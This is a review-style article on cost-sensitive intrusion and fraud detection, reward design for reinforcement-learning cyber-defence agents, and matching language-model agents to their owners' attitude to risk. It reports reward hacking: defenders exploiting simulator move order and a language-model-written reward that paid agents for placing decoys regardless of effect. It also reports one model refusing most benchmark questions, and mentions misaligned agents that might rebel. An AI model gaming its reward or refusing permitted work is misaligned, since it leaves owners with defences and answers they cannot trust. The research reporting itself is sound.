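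Errors on very rare classes are harder to reduce. In the data *ST-GAT* used, the two rarest attacks had three and nine test examples. With three examples, each detection changes recall by 33 percentage points, so nobody can reliably choose a threshold from such data. Musayev found that threshold-moving helped most, raising F1 by 0.120, when there were 15 to 40 common cases for each rare one. Beyond 100 to one, the gain fell to 0.045, plausibly because there were too few rare cases to set the threshold.

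Weighting does not add examples either. *BARS* (2026), another intrusion detection study, notes that weighting and resampling raise recall for rare classes but can cause overfitting or unstable training. However, *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) found that focal loss, which gives more weight to events the model finds hard to classify, was the most effective of the methods it tried, including SMOTE. That test used NSL-KDD, a dataset experts no longer recommend.

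### Costs that differ from case to case

A single ratio is wrong for a bank, because a missed fraud costs as much as the thief takes. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides the fixed cost of an investigation by the amount transferred to set a separate threshold for each transfer. If an investigation costs €10, the bank should check a €1,000 transfer when the chance of fraud exceeds 1%, but a €50 transfer only when it exceeds 20%.

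An unweighted model can handle this without retraining, since the bank knows the amount when it decides. Höppner and colleagues still found that using the amounts during training helped. Their method replaces log loss with the average expected cost of the model's predictions, much as game-focused training for patrols replaces prediction error with the defender's result. They compared it with ordinary training on 31,763 transfers from a large bank, using the same thresholds for both. It reduced the average cost per transfer by €3.25 with gradient boosting and €0.62 with logistic regression.

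This is the strongest fraud evidence for building costs into training, but the advantage did not hold broadly. In a later comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, a team that included three of the same researchers, ordinary gradient boosting with per-case thresholds saved slightly more than the cost-trained version (0.41 compared with 0.39).

Wu's results also favour applying transaction amounts after training. Weighting each fraud by its amount during training raised the share of stolen money in the top 1% of alerts from 18.8% to 24.2%. Multiplying an unweighted model's score by the amount afterwards raised it to 38.4%, but also flagged many more large legitimate purchases, so fraud's share of the flagged money fell from 89% to 33%. Multiplying by the square root of the amount was a compromise that captured 33.5% of the stolen money and ranked frauds much better. A bank that reorders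 its alerts after training can see this trade-off and adjust the weighting the same day.

### What a cost ratio cannot express

Cost-based training and cost-based thresholds both assign a weight to each error and add up the weights, so neither can represent harm that depends on which errors happen together.

Suppose two detectors each face 100 intrusion attempts a year and raise the same number of false alarms. Detector A has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. Detector B catches every attempt in 99% of years and misses all 100 in the other 1%. Both miss one attempt a year on average, so they have the same expected cost at any cost ratio. In the worst 1% of years, however, A misses an average of 4.4 attempts and B misses 100. Real detectors can resemble B, for instance if they have learned to recognise attackers by their addresses. An intruder who finds a blind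 spot like this is likely to use it repeatedly.

A fixed penalty per false alarm gives the same total whether 1,000 false alarms arrive over 100 days or in one morning. A team that can review 50 alerts a day will easily handle the first case, which averages ten false alarms a day. The second creates a backlog of 20 working days, and a real alarm may be waiting in it.

Owners can partly express a fear of one very large loss by overstating its cost. A company with $5 million in reserve might price a $5 million theft at far more than 50 times a $100,000 one, because the larger theft would ruin it. But two thefts of $2.5 million in the same year would also ruin it, and the right price for each depends on whether the other happens. To account for this, the company has to total the losses in each of many past or simulated years and apply its attitude to risk to those totals, for example by calculating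 CVaR.

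## Rewards for agents that defend computer networks

A detector's owners often need to set only two penalties, one for a false alarm and one for a miss. Software that defends a network by itself needs many more, because it chooses among dozens of actions and each one changes what the attacker can do next. Engineers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning, so the proxy objective is the total reward over a simulated attack. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the intended objective as minimising disruption by attackers while ordinary users carry on working.

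### A network inside a simulator

Agents that learn by trial and error make too many mistakes to be trained on a working network, so researchers train them in simulators. Yawning Titan is one of the simplest. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) uses it to simulate a chain of machines. The attacker enters at a fixed point and can spread only from machines it already controls. In each step it attacks with a probability of 90%, always successfully, and otherwise does nothing. The defender also takes one action per step. It can scan the network, restore a machine to a clean state or, in some experiments, place a decoy to detect or delay the attacker. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

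CAGE Challenge 2, a popular benchmark, is more detailed. It has 13 machines in three subnets. The attacker must move from the users' machines through the enterprise servers to an operational server, which it tries to disrupt. The defender has 145 possible actions. Bates and colleagues used MiniCAGE, a faster version without some of the original's bugs.

### What the penalties imply

CAGE 2 has a dense reward, which means that it scores many different states and actions. The best possible total is zero, and the main penalties are:

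| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls a user's machine | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker controls an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per step |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 |

Under this scheme, restoring a user's machine carries the same penalty as leaving it in the attacker's hands for ten steps. If an intrusion there led to no other penalties, the agent would therefore score better by ignoring it in the last nine steps. One disruption of the operational server carries the same penalty as ten restores. The penalty when the attacker controls that server is no higher than for an enterprise server, although the attacker is then much closer to its goal. Bates and colleagues list these equivalences as sources of bias. An agent that plans far enough ahead can partly correct for them, because it also takes into account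 the later penalties that an early intrusion leads to.

Yawning Titan's default reward gives an agent 0.5 points for doing nothing, deducts 1 for restoring a machine, and deducts 1 per compromised machine only when the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. By these terms alone, an agent that did nothing while an attacker held 15 of 50 machines would earn half a point per step. The full reward has further terms, and Bates and colleagues tested a simpler, more sensible version.

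### What the end of a step hides

Simulators have the attacker and defender take turns within each step, and usually calculate the reward after both have moved. Suppose the attacker has compromised two machines when a step begins. It compromises a third, then the defender restores one. At −1 per compromised machine, the reward is −2, the same as if neither side had acted. Neither the reward nor the defender's next observation shows that three machines were briefly compromised.

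Bates and colleagues therefore proposed a ground-truth score, which counts compromised machines both during and at the end of step t and keeps the larger number:

Score(t) = max(m_during, m_end) = max(3, 2) = 3.

Lower scores are better. The score does not depend on the reward used in training, so researchers can use it to compare agents trained on different rewards.

An agent's reward can differ greatly from its ground-truth score. If the attacker moves first in every step, a defender can restore the first machine straight after each attack, and the network will look clean at the end of each of the 100 steps. Agents that earned a point for each clean step learned to do this and scored a perfect 100. Their ground-truth score was 0.9 because the attacker had held a machine during nine steps in ten. No defender can do better in that order of play, but a real intruder might need only the moment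 before the machine is restored to copy a password.

The ground-truth score is still a proxy. It gives the same weight to an office computer and the operational server, and it doesn't penalize restoring machines.

### Five rewards compared

A sparse reward, unlike a dense one, scores only a few states. Bates and colleagues compared three sparse rewards with two dense ones in networks of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 machines. The attacker moved first, second or in a varying order that sometimes gave it two moves in a row. For each combination, they trained 25 agents from different random starts and tested each for 1,000 episodes. The table shows the ground-truth scores with decoys available, averaged over all network sizes and move orders.

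| Reward in each step | Average compromised machines | Average in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative: +1 if no machine is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive: +1 if no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense: −1 per compromised machine, plus penalties for actions | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Simple dense: −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 6.60 |
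| Sparse negative: −1 if all machines are compromised | 10.29 | 10.90 |

The sparse negative reward did badly because a defender that improves even a little seldom loses the whole network, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. The other two sparse rewards did best, and their lead was widest in large networks. With 50 machines, the average number compromised was 6.58 for the sparse positive-negative reward, 9.75 for sparse positive, and 16 to 18 for the dense rewards. The published figure of 8.73 compromised machines for the complex dense reward in the smallest network must be a mistake, because that network has only five machines. The overall average of 6.21 implies a correct value of about 1.65, so the ranking is unaffected.

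Results also varied widely between training runs. In the hardest setting, with 50 machines and a varying order of moves, sparse positive agents lost an average of 27 machines and dense ones 31 or 32. But the best of the 25 sparse positive agents lost only 0.94, while the best dense agent lost about 27. For an owner who can train many agents and keep the best one, the advantage of the sparse reward would be far larger than the difference in averages.

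The simple dense reward probably did not express the wrong objective. When the attacker moves first, restoring after every attack earns the highest possible total under both the simple dense and the sparse positive reward, so a perfect learner would find the same policy with either. In the 50-machine network, all 25 agents trained with the sparse positive reward found this policy and none of those trained with dense rewards did, so the problem there was in the learning rather than the objective.

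The training program may partly explain why the dense rewards did worse. When the team added a constant to the sparse positive reward, performance changed considerably, even though the best policy should have stayed the same. They traced this to the learning algorithm, PPO. Its standard form puts one shared limit on updates to the agent's behaviour and to its forecasts of future reward, and large forecast errors used up that limit. Dense penalties in a big network produce much larger totals, so rescaling them might help, though the study did not try it. PPO can't be the whole explanation, because the dense rewards also did worse with another algorithm, DQN (3.80 and 5.44 compromised machines, compared with 1.12 and 1.48 for the two best sparse rewards).

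The set of actions an agent can choose from also affects how well it defends a network. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) compared agents under CAGE 2's penalties. An ordinary PPO agent allowed 99 harmful attacks per game on average. Two agents that chose from a shorter list of actions, tailored to the signs of intrusion, allowed 29 and 2.

### Where the dense reward won

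An earlier study by the same team, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, compared the sparse positive, sparse negative and simple dense rewards in Yawning Titan. Many of its figures reappear in the 2026 paper, so the two studies are not independent. The dense reward won in three settings, all of them in larger networks where the defender moved first and had no decoys:

| Machines | Sparse positive | Simple dense |
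|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

When the attacker moves last, a step can end with a clean network only if the defender has already cleared every machine and the attacker does nothing, which happens 10% of the time. An untrained agent in a large network will seldom manage to clear every machine, so it rarely earns the point it would learn from. A dense reward still gives it a higher score for eight compromised machines than for nine.

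Decoys removed the difficulty, because a decoy placed before the attack could keep the network clean. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward reached a perfect score of 0 in networks of up to 20 machines. With 50 machines they scored 1.36, compared with 8.42 for agents trained with the dense reward. Adding a penalty for losing the whole network also seems to have helped. The 2026 paper lists 14.31 for the sparse positive-negative reward with 50 machines and no decoys, but its averages imply 1.43, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

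Bates and colleagues therefore recommend sparse rewards only if they fit the goal and the agent meets them often. They add that network defence suits sparse rewards unusually well because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the result may not carry over to other fields.

### Lower risk or a different risk

Bates and colleagues also conclude that sparse rewards produce agents with lower risk. This is true in Yawning Titan, but mainly because the average is lower. For every reward, the worst 5% of cases were only slightly worse than the average. In MiniCAGE, where machines differ in importance, the results conflict.

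| MiniCAGE result | Sparse positive | Default CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, average in the worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Times the attacker gained privileged access to that server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Times the attacker gained privileged access to enterprise servers | 1.31 | 21.80 |

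Here the sparse reward gives +1 when no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet. Its average score is only a little better (lower is better), and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). Its worst 5% of cases are about 54% worse. With DQN, the sparse reward also had a better average (1.48 compared with 1.57) but worse bad cases (2.97 compared with 2.32).

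These last figures are a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. An owner could combine them with the ordinary average, giving weight w to the worst 5% and 1 − w to the average:

Sparse positive: 1.29(1 − w) + 3.11w
Default: 1.41(1 − w) + 2.02w

The two agents are equal when w, the weight on the bad cases, is about 0.10. The sparse agent is the better choice for an owner who gives those cases no weight, and the default is better, by 1.56 to 1.75, for one who gives them a quarter of the weight.

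Even an owner who cares only about averages could prefer the default agent if disrupting the operational server does enough harm. Over 100 steps, the default agent leaves machines compromised for 12 more machine-steps (one machine for one step) but prevents 0.25 disruptions. It is the better choice if a disruption is worse than 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 machine-steps of compromise. The default agent also restores machines 19 more times per episode. If each restore is as bad as one machine-step of compromise, the threshold rises to about 125.

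A company that fears theft more than disruption could reasonably choose the agents trained with the sparse reward instead. Those agents mostly confined attackers to the users' machines. Under the default reward, attackers rarely disrupted the operational server, but they repeatedly gained privileged access to it, and someone with that access could copy whatever the server holds.

Bates and colleagues offer two explanations for the sparse agents' worse tail. The agents may not have explored enough, which tuning could fix. Or the best way to protect the operational server above all else may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck near its target, a strategy they consider untenable in practice. Whether it is untenable depends on what the servers do. For example, a factory might accept it if the operational server controls dangerous machinery.

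Disruptions explain little of the sparse agents' poor average on the default reward (−1.37 per step, compared with −0.99), although the paper also attributes this result to them. By the paper's own counts, there were 0.28 disruptions in 100 steps. At 10 points each, they account for only 0.03 points of the 0.38-point gap per step.

### Training on the worst cases

Bates and colleagues used CVaR only to judge finished agents. In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained agents on it directly, which seems the natural way to make them cautious. Silva used CAGE Challenge 4, where five agents defend a larger network for 500 steps. After each batch of episodes, the program learned only from the worst 10%, or from the single worst episode if the batch was small. Silva also counted how often the agents restored machines,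 against a budget of 50 restores per episode.

| Defender | Average return | Average of worst 10% | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −3,937 | −6,226 | 316 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | −5,131 | −6,509 | 430 |
| Random actions | −5,149 | −6,737 | 426 |
| Trained with a restore budget | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 |
| No action | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 |

Training on only the worst tenth of episodes gave worse results even in the worst cases, and the agents were barely better than random. Discarding the other nine tenths left little data to learn from.

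However, this is weak evidence against the method. Silva ran it once, for 100 episodes (50,000 steps), while the ordinary agents had 200 episodes. Bates and colleagues used 2.5 million steps in MiniCAGE, so even the ordinary agents were probably far from fully trained. In the original competition, the best learning team scored −193 and the best hand-written program scored −113, though Silva cautions that those scores are not directly comparable.

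With a restore budget, the owner sets a limit on restores instead of choosing a penalty for each one, and the program adjusts the penalty. If the budget is 50 restores and a batch averages 350, the penalty rises by 0.01 × (350 − 50) = 3 points. It falls again when the agents stay under budget. The program also blocks further restores once the budget is used up. This method cut the share of episodes over budget from 100% to 0.3%, but the agents scored slightly worse on the simulator's own reward than a defender that took no action. Such a defender also stays within the budget, so meeting the limit doesn't show that an agent is useful.

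### Users and servers that the reward leaves out

Limiting restores is one way to protect people who need their machines. Hicks and colleagues warn that if a simulator has no ordinary users, agents may learn defences that severely disrupt normal traffic. In such a simulator, an agent could block every connection and lose little reward, because there are no users to cut off.

This warning also applies to sparse rewards. Bates and colleagues report that agents trained with sparse rewards used the disruptive restore action less, although nothing in their reward discouraged it. In MiniCAGE, sparse positive agents restored machines 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for agents trained with the default reward. But 63 of those 66 restores were of the five users' machines, so each user would lose their machine about once every eight steps. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, the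 sparse positive agents restored a machine in all 100 steps, compared with 81 to 88 for the dense agents.

CAGE Challenge 4 includes simulated users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the challenge's reward penalises the defenders when those users can't reach a service, including when the defenders' own blocking or restoring is the cause. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) recommends making the penalty for a restore depend on how many users it affects and what kind they are. Restoring a shared server at noon would then carry a larger penalty than restoring an idle laptop.

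A reward can also leave out whole machines. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, added a database server, a front-end server and an authentication server to CAGE 2 but not to its reward. The agent trained on that reward earned the highest score of all, yet left the three servers about as badly exposed as a defender that only watched. Because the team omitted the servers on purpose, the result shows how completely an agent can neglect machines missing from its reward, but not how often engineers forget to include one.

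They compared two repairs. The first added a bonus for protecting the servers and retrained the agent. With 16 machines, 91% of its actions then served the chosen priority, but in the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, it went back to ignoring the servers. The second left the trained agent alone and mixed its choices with those of a simple rule that favours the servers:

π = (1 − α) × π_trained + α × π_rule

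Here π is the probability of each action, and the operator can change α during an attack. As networks grew, the share of actions that served the priority stayed at about 51% when α was 0.5 and nearly 100% when α was 1. Those percentages mostly reflect α, which sets how often the program follows the rule.

Damage to the servers is a better test. One version followed the rule only while a protected server was under attack. When it prioritized confidentiality or integrity, the damage fell to near zero within 20 steps, though it did less well at keeping all three servers available. An owner can change its priorities without retraining, much like moving a detector's threshold. However, it reacts one step late because it starts following the rule only after the attacker has hit a server.

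### Rewards written by a language model

Setting dozens of reward values by hand is slow, so some researchers have used a language model to do it. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 an expert's reward function for a simulated network of 15 machines and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

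The expert's version subtracted 20 points for placing a decoy. The model changed this to a gain of 20 points, plus 2 more in later steps, and subtracted 5 points for doing nothing. An agent could then earn points by placing decoys whether or not they stopped anyone, which encourages reward hacking. After the researchers refined their request, the second version penalized each decoy by 5 points.

The model also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the attacker's rewards, which form part of the defender's reward in training. The table shows how many steps passed before the attacker first did serious damage. In 95% of test episodes, it took more steps than the number shown, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

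| Attacker's rewards | Expert's defender reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the expert's defender against the baseline attacker and the second rewrite against the other two. But the attacker followed the same fixed program throughout, and they found that its behaviour hardly changed. The rows therefore compare nine ways of training a defender against what is effectively one attacker, so there is no reason to switch defenders. The best choice by this measure would be the defender that reached 18. Even that ranking is uncertain, because with 50 test episodes each figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks.

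The experiment shows that a language model can produce a usable reward, but also that the model can reverse the sign of a penalty in its first attempt without being asked to.

### From the simulator to a real network

The guidelines that Hicks and colleagues published in April 2026 draw on a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government. The guidelines divide the gap between simulator and reality into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap covers differences in the network, its users and its attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning the defence problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. For example, a reward that ignored half of a company's servers would leave a large modelling gap even if a perfect copy of the network had closed the virtualisation gap.

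The guidelines advise engineers to justify every reward term by the purpose of the defence and to prefer sparse rewards that the agent can realistically reach. This advice is not independent support for the experiments above, because Hicks and Bates led both projects and the guidelines cite the experiments' results. The advice on evaluation has a broader basis than these experiments. Average reward shows only how well an agent has optimised the reward, so the guidelines advise engineers to also record which machines the attacker reached and how the defender responded.

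Simulators can also contain artefacts, which are quirks that an agent learns to exploit but that don't exist on a real network. One example is a fixed order of moves, since real attackers don't wait for the defender to act. In Yawning Titan, varying the order greatly worsened the average results for all five rewards with PPO.

Few studies test how much of an agent's skill carries over when it is moved out of the simulator it was trained in. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that most work with these simulators never tests agents outside them. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites transfer experiments with success rates as low as 66%. Those experiments only moved agents from a simulator to an emulated network, which runs real software but has no real users or attackers. A British defence research programme has gone further, transferring an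 agent from the PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay that the transfer had some success after a lot of engineering work.

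## Giving an AI agent its user's attitude to risk

A company can put a language-model agent in charge of security incidents without writing a reward function, by telling it to keep intruders out and the business running. That instruction doesn't specify how much worse an average outcome the company would accept to avoid a disaster, so the agent acts on whatever attitude to risk its training produced. Risk alignment is the task of giving the agent the right attitude to risk.

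### Two owners and one suspicious server

Suppose the agent sees weak signs that an intruder has reached a server. If it leaves the server running, there are three possible outcomes, valued here from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The signs were a false alarm | 90% | 100 |
| An intruder steals some files | 8% | 50 |
| Ransomware shuts the company down | 2% | 0 |

Isolating the server interrupts a day's work but stops any intruder, and is worth 90. Leaving it running is worth 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 0 = 94 on average. Two competent owners could accept all these numbers and still disagree, with one choosing the higher average and the other giving up 4 points to rule out the worst outcome. The values already include how much each loss would harm the company, so the disagreement doesn't come from one company having smaller reserves.

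*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report partly funded by OpenAI, treats an attitude to risk as a third ingredient of a decision, alongside beliefs and values. This attitude can't be inferred from preferences between guaranteed outcomes. Two owners could both rank a false alarm as the best outcome, followed by isolation, theft and ransomware, and differ only over how much a small chance of ransomware should count.

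### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility (REU) puts a number on that difference. It orders the outcomes from worst to best, starts with the value of the worst, and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight. For three outcomes with values u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃,

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂),

where P₂ is the chance of getting at least the second outcome, P₃ is the chance of getting the third, and r is the owner's risk function. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average of 94. If r(p) = p², leaving the server running is worth

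0 + 0.98² × 50 + 0.90² × 50 = 48.0 + 40.5 = 88.5.

That is less than 90, so this owner isolates the server. If one draw from a gamble has probability p of reaching a given level, two independent draws both reach it with probability p², so this owner values a gamble at the average of the worse of two draws. With r(p) = pᵏ, isolation becomes the better choice when k exceeds about 1.72. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* confirms that a convex risk function, such as p², describes a risk-avoidant person. An appendix to Clatterbuck and colleagues' report reverses the rule for exponents, although its worked example is correct.

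A defender of standard expected utility theory could reply that the second owner dislikes gambling with the company, and so puts a lower value on leaving the server running and getting lucky. Clatterbuck and colleagues keep values and risk attitudes separate, partly because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is the value a person puts on an outcome, and getting nothing has a value of 0, then under expected utility theory the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m). The second implies the reverse, so no values for the two sums fit both choices. With r(p) = p², both preferences follow whenever u($5m) is between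 1.21 and 2.99 times u($1m).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections to theories that allow this flexibility, including that people who follow them may turn down free information and make plans that they later abandon. A security agent built this way might decline a harmless scan that could settle whether the server was infected.

### Matching the owner, offering settings or imposing limits

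Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of designs. At one end, the agent is a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. At the other, the developer fixes the agent's attitude without the user's input. In between, a developer could let the agent copy the user's attitude within limits, or offer a menu of cautious, moderate and bold agents, much as pension providers offer a few ready-made portfolios.

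Whether an agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends partly on why that attitude matters. Suppose a cautious owner wants a server shut down, but the agent leaves it running and the alarm turns out to be false. If caution is only a means of protecting the company, the owner has lost nothing, and this view allows experts to choose a better strategy than the owner's. If the owner also minds being exposed to the risk, the agent has done something wrong despite the good result, which favours matching the owner's attitude.

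Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the menu. It lets developers rule out reckless settings and requires only a rough idea of what each user wants, which is about as much as current methods can reliably provide.

### Learning the attitude

The simplest way to learn a user's attitude to risk is to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using a 0–10 scale to assign each user to one of five classes. They describe a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which answers to a question about general willingness to take risks predicted behaviour fairly reliably. Reports about particular past decisions are less reliable, because people forget the options they rejected and like to present themselves well. A general score is also coarse. Attitudes to risk in areas such as health, driving and money correlated at only about 0.5, so someone who drives fast may still want their network managed cautiously.

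Records of an owner's past choices avoid errors of memory and concern the right kind of decision, but those choices depend on the owner's beliefs as well as their attitude to risk. An owner who isolated the server in the example may be risk averse, or may be risk neutral and think an intrusion twice as likely. On that belief, the chances are 80%, 16% and 4%, and leaving the server running is worth only 88 on average, so a risk-neutral owner would isolate it too. A company may also have too few serious incidents to learn from.

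Choices between lotteries remove this ambiguity by stating the odds. In a well-known list by the economists Holt and Laury, each of ten rows offers a choice between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. The safer option is worth more on average in the fourth row ($1.76 against $1.60) but less in the fifth ($1.80 against about $1.98), so a risk-neutral person switches to the riskier option in the fifth row. Between 56% and 81% of participants, depending on the condition, were risk averse.

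The precision is misleading, however. People take fewer risks when the money is real, and increasing the stakes makes them more cautious only if they will actually be paid. Different lottery methods even identify different people as the most cautious. Answers also depend on wording. In an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An owner might answer differently when asked about "servers kept running" than about "servers lost".

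Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend broad categories, separate questions for each domain, and choices that resemble real decisions. For a security agent, this could mean asking the owner about realistic incidents instead of bets on coin flips.

### The attitudes that language models display

An agent has an attitude to risk before anyone tries to match it to a user. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that, in four sets of lottery choices, ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini were generally more risk averse than the people they were meant to simulate. Asking the models in Chinese instead of English moved their answers further from the real respondents' answers.

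Newer models are often closer to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and repeated each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which it switches from the gamble to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model typically gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, so it scores about 9.5. The certainty equivalents of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6.

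The next table adds two variations. The middle columns show certainty equivalents when a model chose for itself or for a human. The last column shows how far the model's certainty equivalent fell below the average payoff of a gamble for dollars, as that average rose from $10 to $10 million.

| Model | For itself | For a human | Discount, $10 to $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 0% to 8% |
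| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 10% to 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 5% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 5% to 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | Not reported |

Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral about tokens but not about dollars, and all four models with figures in the last column became more cautious as the stakes rose. A trial on office laptops therefore might not predict how an agent will treat the payment system.

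Rewording the question in 37 ways and adding 31 irrelevant sentences had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.9 tokens on each set, even after the team left out the most variable fifth of the results. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable.

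Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the steadier models just calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one. That would make them predictable but insensitive to an owner's circumstances. Of the answers that maximised expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's ignored the scenario altogether, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's. Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one about a teachers' pension fund, it preferred a sure 6% return to an even chance of 12% or 2%, because the fund had fixed obligations. The owner of a fragile company might want an agent that reasons this way, even if its answers vary more.

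Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the team left it out of the main analysis. In a scenario about its own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. In security, refusing is not necessarily cautious, because an agent that declines to choose leaves the suspicious server running.

These tests used only even odds, whereas the server decision depends on a 2% chance of disaster. They also gave participants the odds, which nobody is given in a real incident. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone, triage patients and invest money. Participants rated the danger before choosing how boldly to act, which separated their judgement of the risk from their response to it. Five models kept almost the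 same order of caution across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task correlated only weakly, and not statistically significantly, with the order in either of the others. The team set Grok 4 aside, so the evidence for a stable attitude comes from only five of the six models.

### Changing a model's attitude

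Both instructions and training can change these attitudes. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and either put them in the prompt or trained models to behave as if the prompt contained them. They targeted a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars. An agent with this function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $38.

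All four models followed the prompt well. Training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models when the questions kept the benchmark's format. When the team changed the format, for example by hiding the decision inside a larger task, the best character-trained Qwen models chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on benchmark questions. On Gemma, the direct methods did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma was too cautious on every question designed to test its *degree* of caution. Training also had the unintended effect of making all four models favor immediate rewards more.

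Dhoot and colleagues wanted agents to be cautious about their own resources, so that people could pay a misaligned agent to cooperate instead of rebelling. They were not trying to match a user's attitude to risk, and on the Gemma models the caution transferred only weakly to decisions about a user's money. Their target level of risk aversion would also suit few companies, because an agent with it would take a certain $70 over an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. A security agent would need a risk-aversion coefficient chosen for its owner's finances.

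*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose caution an operator can adjust while it is running, including to levels absent from training. This method could be used to offer owners a menu of risk settings. But it comes from research on preventing rare harmful answers, so an owner would still have to check that changing the setting also changes decisions about servers. A model's attitude to risk can also shift for bad reasons. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered the model Qwen3 towards fear, and it became more risk averse about gains. An alarming incident report might conceivably have the same effect on a security agent.

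### Who should set the agent's caution

The case for ignoring the owner's caution is strongest when an agent makes many small decisions. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept 100. The average gain is $125 a bet (their report says $250), and the chance of losing money overall falls from 50% to about 7%. The same risk function can explain both choices. With r(p) = p² and every dollar counted equally, one bet is worth −$312.50, but 100 independent bets taken together are worth about $7,600. An agent that applied this owner's attitude to each bet separately would refuse all 100, against the owner's wishes.

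Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that an agent standing in for an individual user should be able to share that user's aversion to risk. Thoma argues that an agent standing in for a designer or regulator should instead be risk neutral, because the designer or regulator controls many agents at once and each choice is part of a large total.

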